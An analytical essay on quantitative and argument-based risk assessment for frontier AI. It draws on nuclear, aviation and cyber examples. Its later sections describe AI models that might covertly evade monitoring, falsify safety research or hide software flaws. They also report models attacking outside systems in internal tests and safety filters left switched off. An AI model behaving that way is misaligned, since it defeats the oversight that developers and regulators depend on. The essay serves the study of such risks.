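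| Serious harm follows, if someone misuses it | 1 in 25 | Comparable past events, simulations, expert judgement |

Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives 1 in 500. Assessors can rarely read a link's probability directly from the evidence. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for instance, assessors treat this as partial evidence and must record how closely the test resembled real misuse.

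Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten. They also choose one of six severity bands, which for deaths start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. A fixed table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. A 1 in 500 chance of an event that kills at least 700 people is level 5. If the probability were ten times lower, the level would be 4. The broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or three will often fall in the same band.

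The final report card keeps the highest risk level in each part of the catalogue, so that averaging does not obscure the worst scenario. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, add their accident sequences together. Ten separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 700 people, have about the same combined risk as the single scenario above, but their highest level would be 4 instead of 5. To see the combined effect of many moderate dangers, which was Farmer's concern, a reader has to consult the accompanying table, which counts the scenarios in each pair of bands.

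When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate that they can still defend. This pessimistic rule is closer to deterministic analysis than to a best estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that different teams may not reproduce each other's results exactly, and their spreadsheet tool was still an early version in its first user tests. They claim only that a documented estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is a better basis for decisions than an unexamined intuition.

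### Following a cyber attack through a network

A single chain is hard to use when one cause affects several links. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node influences another. The probability of each of a node's possible states depends on the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the rest.

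Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or install harmful software. The network links the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters, among other things, to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They describe its structure but don't work through the numbers. A simplified version using results they cite shows how the calculation would work.

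In one experiment, an automated AI system researched its targets and wrote to them, and 54 per cent clicked on the link, compared with 12 per cent for conventional phishing messages. If attackers used such a system for 30 per cent of their messages (an invented figure), the overall chance of a click would be 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 25 per cent. The network can also be used to reason from effect to cause. If someone has clicked, the chance that AI wrote the message is 0.162 divided by 0.246, or about two-thirds.

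In the same experiment, an AI model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages. If an employer's filter did equally well against both kinds, fewer than 1 message in 100 would lead to a click. The attacker's AI is equally capable with or without the filter, which is why Jackson and colleagues object to judging risk by a yes-or-no capability test alone.

These numbers vary widely in reliability. The click and detection rates come from one experiment and may not hold in an ordinary office. The share of messages written by AI would have to come from industry and police reports, and Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate a threat to increase demand for protection.

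*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) fills in networks for nine kinds of attack. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company, steals its files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The expected yearly loss is the product of four quantities: the number of groups, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, moving through the company's systems and encrypting the files.

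In an invented example, if 50 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeeded and each success did $500,000 of damage, the expected loss would be $25 million a year. If AI raised each of these four quantities by only 30 per cent, the loss would nearly triple, to about $71 million. These modest increases are the AI counterpart of Farmer's ordinary breakdowns. Across the nine networks, Murray and colleagues found no single quantity that consistently accounted for most of the change in risk.

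The researchers took their figures for the world without AI assistance from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press. Most of these figures date from before criminals used AI widely, and the records are patchy, partly because attackers seldom publish their failures. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine security experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given test problem and all the easier ones. The problems came from two sets, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

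The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. The researchers drew many random samples from the resulting distributions, one expert at a time, to get a spread of possible losses. For a new model, the input to the network is the hardest problem the model solves.

The nine experts covered only the ransomware attack on small companies. For the other eight attacks, the researchers relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, which they prompted to answer as five imaginary experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. For the ransomware attack, which both the AI and the human experts assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70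 per cent lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's.

With the AI models of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the AI gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed the small chance of a very large loss and so lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

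### When the calculation itself is wrong

Lewis's group had complained that the error ranges in WASH-1400 were too narrow. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a deeper problem. A risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. To get the actual probability, a reader has to allow for the chance that it is not:

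P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The second half of the formula then comes to 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, so the report's calculation hardly affects the answer.

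A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious flaws occur in physics too. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because of a reaction involving one form of lithium, which their model had left out.

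Their main case is the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had calculated that the collider had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. They relied partly on the Earth and other bodies in space having survived natural collisions. Five years after the collider started, two researchers pointed out that nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk. So for five years, the stated probability had less support than its readers thought, although the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

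The objection matters most for very small estimates. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed makes little difference. Models of AI risk are much less reliable than those in particle physics, so for them the problem starts at higher probabilities. The earlier chain gave a result of 1 in 500. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the chain is badly wrong, and a 1 in 10 chance of the harm if it is, the overall probability is about 1 in 85. A developer who reported a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe from a frontier model would be claiming far more confidence in the analysis than anyone could justify.

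Deterministic analysis is just as vulnerable to flawed arguments. As Ord and colleagues note, an argument that a disaster is impossible shows only that it is impossible if the argument is correct. The formula is therefore no reason to prefer a fixed list to a probability, though it strengthens Hansson's case for margins.

Supporters of estimation reply that their methods reveal weak points. In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a given step would succeed, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input adds to the uncertainty of the result, found that all four quantities contributed similar amounts. A regulator can conclude from this that better data on ransom payments alone would not make the total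 trustworthy. A bare statement that a model poses "low" risk would give the regulator nothing comparable to check.

This reply is convincing for weaknesses inside the risk model. But a sensitivity analysis only varies the numbers analysts put in, so it cannot reveal a scenario they never thought of. Experts who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other, and five experts simulated by one AI model are especially likely to share its mistakes.

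Ord and colleagues recommend other checks for such errors. Separate groups can repeat the calculation, or reach the answer by an independent argument that would still hold if the first one failed. One team can try to show that the danger is real while another tries to make an objective estimate. Analysts can also test whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. This last check is practical for phishing and ransomware, which cause losses every year. It is much harder for an engineered pandemic, where there are few smaller events to count and an error in the estimate would do the most harm.

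## The case for combining fixed requirements with risk limits

A fixed list of accidents can omit the one that happens, and a probability estimate can contain unnoticed errors. Because the two methods fail in different ways, regulators in several industries use both. Usually, every plant or aircraft must meet the fixed requirements, however low its estimated risk. Analysts then estimate probabilities to check whether meeting the requirements is enough, and to find requirements that are too weak or needlessly strict.

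### Two reasons for having several barriers

Engineers who accept this arrangement can still disagree about how far a risk estimate should change the fixed requirements. In nuclear regulation, the disagreement has centred on defence in depth. *On the role of defense in depth in risk-informed regulation* (Sorensen, Apostolakis and others, 1999) describes a structuralist and a rationalist view of it.

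Structuralists treat successive barriers as valuable in themselves. They ask what would happen if a barrier failed, and require another one to deal with that failure. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, sums up their attitude to probabilities as "regardless of low risk, meet requirements". On this view, an operator must build a containment even if it calculates that the core will almost never melt.

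Rationalists value barriers because engineers know too little about how accidents start and develop. A plant therefore needs more protection where the uncertainty is greater, and PRA can help to identify those places. An operator with good evidence that a barrier adds almost no protection could ask to remove it.

Sorensen suggested a compromise in which the structuralist view governs the general principles and the rationalist view governs the details. A regulator might require emergency cooling and a containment whatever the risk estimates show, but use the estimates to decide how often operators should test the pumps. The compromise doesn't settle where the general principles end, but it does protect against a weakness in the rationalist view. The largest uncertainty may come from something the analysts left out, which their own estimate of the uncertainty will not include.

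### Safety goals as a benchmark

The NRC's safety goals grew out of the official inquiry into Three Mile Island, according to *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors. The 1986 policy has two general aims. People living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity. The limits of 0.1 per cent, for prompt deaths and for cancer, quantify these aims.

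NRC staff later worked out three limits that are easier to calculate:

- Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years.
- A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years.
- If the core is damaged, the chance that the containment fails should be less than 1 in 10.

The third limit uses probability to preserve a structuralist requirement. A plant with no containment would meet the limit on large releases if its core melted only once in 10 million years, but it would still not meet the third limit.

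The staff derived these limits by assuming an accident that bypasses the containment of a large water-cooled reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. White points out that the limits may be far too strict for a 5-megawatt microreactor, which has about one five-hundredth of the power and much less radioactive material to release.

The NRC has used the goals to inform its decisions, but has not made meeting them a condition for a licence. In 2023, its staff proposed doing so in new rules for advanced reactors. All four commissioners opposed this. In March 2024, they told the staff to require a "comprehensive plant risk metric" instead, as one of several requirements. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, observed that the existing rules did not need a legal limit on total risk because their deterministic requirements together already made the case for safety. Many of those requirements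 do not suit new kinds of reactor, so the NRC has to rely more on the risk estimate for those reactors.

### Five principles for changing a licence

The clearest example of the combined approach is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. It covers requests to change the terms of a plant's licence, for instance to test equipment less often. A change should satisfy five principles:

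- It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is explicitly asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
- The operator monitors the effects of the change.

The numerical limits belong to the fourth principle. They apply to core damage and to large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect the people nearby.

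| Added core damage per year | Added large early releases per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the request, normally without needing the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

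In the earlier example of two independent emergency pumps, a broken pipe led to core damage once in 10 million years. Suppose the owner asks to remove one pump. Core damage from this cause would rise to once in 100,000 years, an increase of 0.0000099 per year, which falls just inside the middle row. If the plant's total core damage frequency stayed below once in 10,000 years and releases stayed within their own limits, the change would meet the risk limits. The request would still fail on the first two principles, because a plant with one pump does not meet the single-failure criterion and has lost its redundancy.

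The NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries between the rows blurry, because a PRA is too approximate to show exactly which side a request falls on. Reviewers look harder at a request the closer it is to a boundary. But when operators may approve a change themselves, they must treat the limits as firm and take anything above them to the NRC. Firm limits for operators partly answer the worry that an interested party will exploit a favourable estimate.

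The guide also limits what operators can do with many small changes. Ten changes that each added slightly less than 1 in a million would together add almost 1 in 100,000, so the NRC expects the decision process to track their cumulative effect. An operator who bundles several changes also should not offset added risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements against rare ones, such as earthquakes.

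In theory, the NRC could have let operators drop every measure that the legal minimum of protection did not require. It chose a stricter policy because estimates are uncertain and new safety problems still appear in a mature industry. It values defence in depth partly as protection against kinds of failure that neither PRA nor traditional analysis includes.

### Two tests for aircraft systems

Aviation applies a fixed requirement and a probability limit to the same failure. Under US rules for large passenger aircraft, no single failure may be catastrophic, and catastrophic failures must also be extremely improbable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the limit at one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

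The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a functional hazard assessment, which identifies how the aircraft's functions could fail and how serious each failure would be. Manufacturers must then show that no single failure would be catastrophic and that catastrophic failures would occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a vital part fails only once in 10 billion hours. That meets the probability limit, but the design is still unacceptable if losing that part alone could bring the aircraft down. If the manufacturer instead uses two independent parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, no single failure is catastrophic, but both parts will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often.

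Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from the accident record. Aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these. To do no worse, a new design had to keep the combined probability of catastrophic system failures below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about 100 such possible failures, and divided the total equally among them.

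Test flights cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion before an aircraft enters service. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is useful partly because inspectors can check compliance by examining the design, even if they distrust the manufacturer's failure rate estimates.

### From five industries to AI

Touzet and colleagues interpret their survey of five industries as showing that regulators use the two methods for different purposes, requiring deterministic guarantees against events that society will not accept and probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks. They outline a similar system for AI, in which developers would have to model the risks of their systems and independent experts would audit the results. A regulator would compare the estimates with a limit set in advance before certifying a model for release.

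The survey shows that industries can combine fixed requirements with risk limits, but not that doing so made them safe, because it includes no comparison with industries that use only one method. The proportions also vary so much, from submarine certification to banking, that an AI regulator could cite the survey to support almost any mixture.

In nuclear power and aviation, risk estimates supplement fixed requirements that engineers know how to meet. AI developers have no such guarantees for a frontier model's behaviour, so they need something else as a minimum requirement. The most developed proposal is to use capability thresholds.

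### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They did not specify whether to define the thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in some other way. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend using both abilities and risk estimates, in a fixed order.

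A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Analysts then build threat models for that harm, starting with a few important ones because they can't build a complete set. Next, they estimate the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards, and identify safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit. When deciding whether to release a model, the company relies mainly on whether the model has reached the capability threshold and whether the safeguards are in place.

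Koessler and colleagues prefer to base decisions on capabilities because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. But they think capability thresholds chosen without a risk limit are likely to be inconsistent. A company could accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without realising it, because the two sets of tests have no common unit. A limit expressed in expected deaths or dollars would make the two risks comparable. Committing to the limit beforehand would also make it harder for the company to argue later that whatever risk a new model poses is acceptable.

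The proposal cites the NRC as a precedent, since the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. However, the NRC adopted those goals when reactors already had to meet an extensive set of fixed rules, which still applied if a risk estimate was wrong. An AI company following the proposal would use the estimate to create the rule, so a mistake in the estimate would become part of the minimum requirement.

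### Choosing the limit

Other industries have no agreed risk limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year and acceptable at 1 in a million. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times rarer, which makes its limit line steeper than Farmer's.

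A risk limit also means little until someone defines what it covers. US regulators had separate limits of about 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which hardly changed the total. For AI, if ten developers each released a model that used up a limit of 1 in 10,000, the combined risk could be about 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues warn against letting each company measure its added risk against a world that already contains its competitors' models. Every company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so.

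Several industries divide risk into tiers rather than rely on a single cutoff. For British nuclear plants, the regulator regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI company whose model fell in a middle tier might have to run further tests, or notify a regulator with the power to stop the release.

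The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses tiers. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the July 2025 version must define measurable tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for abilities the tests missed, later improvements to the model and ways around the safeguards. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

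The Code also asks signatories to model these risks, as Touzet and colleagues note, but it does not set an acceptable probability. It therefore covers most of the steps that Koessler and colleagues recommend, but leaves the first step of choosing the limit to the company that wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to choose the limit, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept among the stages of AI risk management that need further work.

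### How much one uncertain number matters

The following example of the derivation uses invented numbers. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add, on average, no more than one successful biological attack per 10,000 years. Five groups each attempt one attack per year. An attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with unguarded access to it.

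The model then adds 0.00099 to the chance that an attempt succeeds. For five groups, this means an expected 0.00495 additional successful attacks per year. The limit is 0.0001, about 2 per cent of that figure, so safeguards must prevent about 98 per cent of the added risk.

The same numbers also give the capability threshold. Dividing the limit among five attempts allows each one an added chance of success of 2 in 100,000. An unguarded model therefore reaches the limit when it raises the chance of success per attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of groups.

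| Groups trying each year | Attacks added per year without safeguards | Added risk that safeguards must stop | Chance of success at which an unguarded model reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00099 | 90% | 11 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.00495 | 98% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 0.0495 | 99.8% | 1.2 in 100,000 |

Safeguards can let through about one-fiftieth of the added risk if there are five groups, but only about one five-hundredth if there are fifty. Going from five groups to fifty also lowers the capability threshold from tripling an attacker's chance of success to raising it by a fifth. A trial that compares people working with and without the model might detect a tripling, but ordinary differences between participants could easily hide an increase of a fifth.

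The number of groups is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them, so a company that derived its threshold alone would have to guess the number. The chance of success with the model's help is just as important. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, safeguards would have to stop 99.8 per cent of the added risk even with only five groups.

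Koessler and colleagues accept that unreliable estimates are the main objection to risk limits. They reply that an estimate should inform the choice of a capability threshold without determining it. A company should also consult experts and follow established principles of safe design, such as redundancy, and it may reject an estimate that it has good reason to distrust. To make biased estimates harder to produce, the company could ask different assessors to judge different steps of an attack, and regulators could make their own estimates. They add that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model.

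This last point is convincing. A company that installs safeguards good enough for five groups is relying on there being few attackers, even if it has never written down a number. But deciding by capabilities does not remove the uncertainty. The assumption of five groups is still built into the threshold, just as the 2,441-megawatt reactor is built into the NRC's limits. If a more capable model encouraged people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise attempt, tests of its abilities would not reveal the change. Koessler and colleagues suggest using direct risk estimates as a second check, in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date. That check would help here only if someone with access to current intelligence kept revising the estimated number of groups.

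A regulator could instead assume a pessimistic fifty groups, as deterministic analysts assume a pessimistic size for a pipe break, and require safeguards that stop 99.8 per cent of the added risk. This would require stricter filters, which would probably turn away more legitimate biologists, and much more evidence that the safeguards work. If test attempts were independent and typical of real misuse, about 150 in a row without a success would support a claim, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that the safeguards stop 98 per cent of attempts. A claim of 99.8 per cent would take about 1,500, and real attackers could still try something the testers had not.

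## The case for judging each system by a structured safety argument

Some engineers and regulators want the developer of each system to write a safety case, a document that argues that the system is safe and presents all the evidence. They think a competent reviewer should judge whether the system is safe by deciding whether that argument succeeds, rather than by relying on a fixed test or a computed risk alone.

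British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that critics of the older design rules thought those rules gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

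### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A safety case starts from a claim about an outcome, for example that a reactor is safe enough to run. The evidence for that claim consists of test results, calculations and records. The argument gives the reasons why this evidence is enough, and the context is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. A successful pump test in a cool, dry building is evidence, but the operator still has to explain why the pump would also work in a building full of steam.

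This structure allows British nuclear operators to use deterministic and probabilistic evidence in the same case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects them to analyse design-basis accidents, estimate probabilities and study severe accidents beyond the design basis. All three support the claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In the earlier example of a plant with two emergency pumps, the operator could calculate that one pump keeps the cladding below its temperature limit, then use a fault tree to estimate how often both pumps would fail. If the fault tree revealed that the pumps shared a switchboard, the operator would have to install a second one or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

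Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer claims that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people, arguing that it is not capable enough to do so. Experts choose "red lines", levels of ability below which they consider the model harmless, and tests show that the model has not reached them. The developer also leaves a margin for later improvements and must write a new case once they use it up.

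The sketch combines a risk limit with capability thresholds, but no test of a model's abilities could directly show a risk as low as 1 in 10 million, so the developer has to justify the link between the thresholds and the limit. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that a company making a safety case must explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that it followed the framework.

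### How Anthropic argues that its models are not hiding anything

The AI company Anthropic now relies less on fixed safety levels and more on what it calls "strong arguments". The most formal argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment. This roughly means that a model pursues goals, or uses methods, that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic worries that a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could, for example, falsify safety research or hide a software flaw for a later model to exploit. The argument mainly covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally.

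Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

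Anthropic then rates the factors, singly or together, in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist (Claim 3) | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and limited to some contexts | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

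Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is the ability to deliberately defeat the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test its models. The evidence is that the models did poorly on tests of four skills: reasoning without writing their thoughts down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

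Claim 1 supports Claim 3, because a model that cannot hide pervasive misalignment would probably have shown it. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for Claim 3, each with its own rating:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", partly because the results were easy to spot.
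- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
- Tests of the models' behaviour before wider use make it "unlikely".

From these, Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four separate reasons to doubt it can justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone. But the first and last both assume that a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of it, so they could fail together if Claim 1 is false, as two pumps can when they share a switchboard.

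Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer takes "unlikely" to mean a 20 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false.

| | Claim 1 is true | Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's probability | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | 2% | 20% |
| Share of the harm that gets past safeguards | 40% | 90% |
| The last two multiplied | 0.8% | 18% |

Weighting the two columns by their probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 4.2 per cent. That is more than five times the 0.8 per cent a reviewer would get by assuming Claim 1 is true, and about 85 per cent of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. Anthropic may have allowed for that case when it chose the words "very unlikely", but a reader can't tell from the wording.

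The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Mowshowitz accepts Claim 1 for now but rejects Claim 6, because people are unlikely to have dealt with pervasive misalignment they haven't detected.

Anthropic reasons that the three kinds together pose a "very low" risk. It raised this to "low" because of increased uncertainty. It also had to add the risk from dangers outside the eight routes to catastrophe it had considered, and the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Anthropic rates this last risk "low", and Mowshowitz points out that a total cannot be lower than one of its parts.

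In February, Anthropic had put the overall risk at "very low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models attacked outside computer systems during internal tests. These incidents also weaken Claim 5, which Anthropic supports partly by arguing that a model would have to try many times to cause serious harm, that the company would be monitoring some of those attempts, and that staff would notice at least one. But the company discovered the attacks only in a large retrospective review, begun after a similar incident at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should be confident that Anthropic would notice the next one.

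### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Anthropic's report covers models that already exist, whereas OpenAI wants developers to make the argument earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

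Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says developers must show in their documentation how they prevent training from rewarding bad behaviour, confine the model to a closed computing environment, and monitor it. They must also keep tamper-proof records of what the model does. If nobody responds to a priority safety alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

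Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the safety case, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

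The automatic pause is a deterministic rule in an otherwise argument-based system. It applies whether or not the training team believes the alert is serious, and an auditor can check from the records that it was followed. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they show what the company intends but not yet how well the process works.

### Setting out to prove that a system is safe

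Leveson made the best-known objection to safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and explaining away evidence that it isn't. She thought analysts should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the case had missed the key dangers. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what their writers already believe.

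A safety case can also go wrong because nobody has checked a basic fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic published its previous risk report during this period, in February 2026. An inspector who checked whether the filters were on would have found the problem without assessing any argument.

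Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases but think that AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In most of the AI literature they reviewed, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong, but an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that uses test results to directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

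Feakins and colleagues' own example starts from the claim that a model does not lead to catastrophe and considers two dangers: that the model helps with weapons of mass destruction, and that it only pretends to be aligned. For each, the developer must describe the controls it used during development, at release and afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet their criticism by requiring the safety argument during training. Anthropic's third line of evidence for Claim 3 concerns how it trained the models. Neither shows that the developer chose the safer design when it had a choice, which is the kind of evidence Feakins and colleagues most want.

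Defenders of safety cases have one reply to the charge of bias in outside review, though its value depends on what the reviewers can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's misalignment argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning but can't check whether, for example, a filter was switched off.

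METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data, when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI models speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of checking a developer's. A separate assessment gives better protection against confirmation bias, because the company does not choose the argument that the reviewer starts from.

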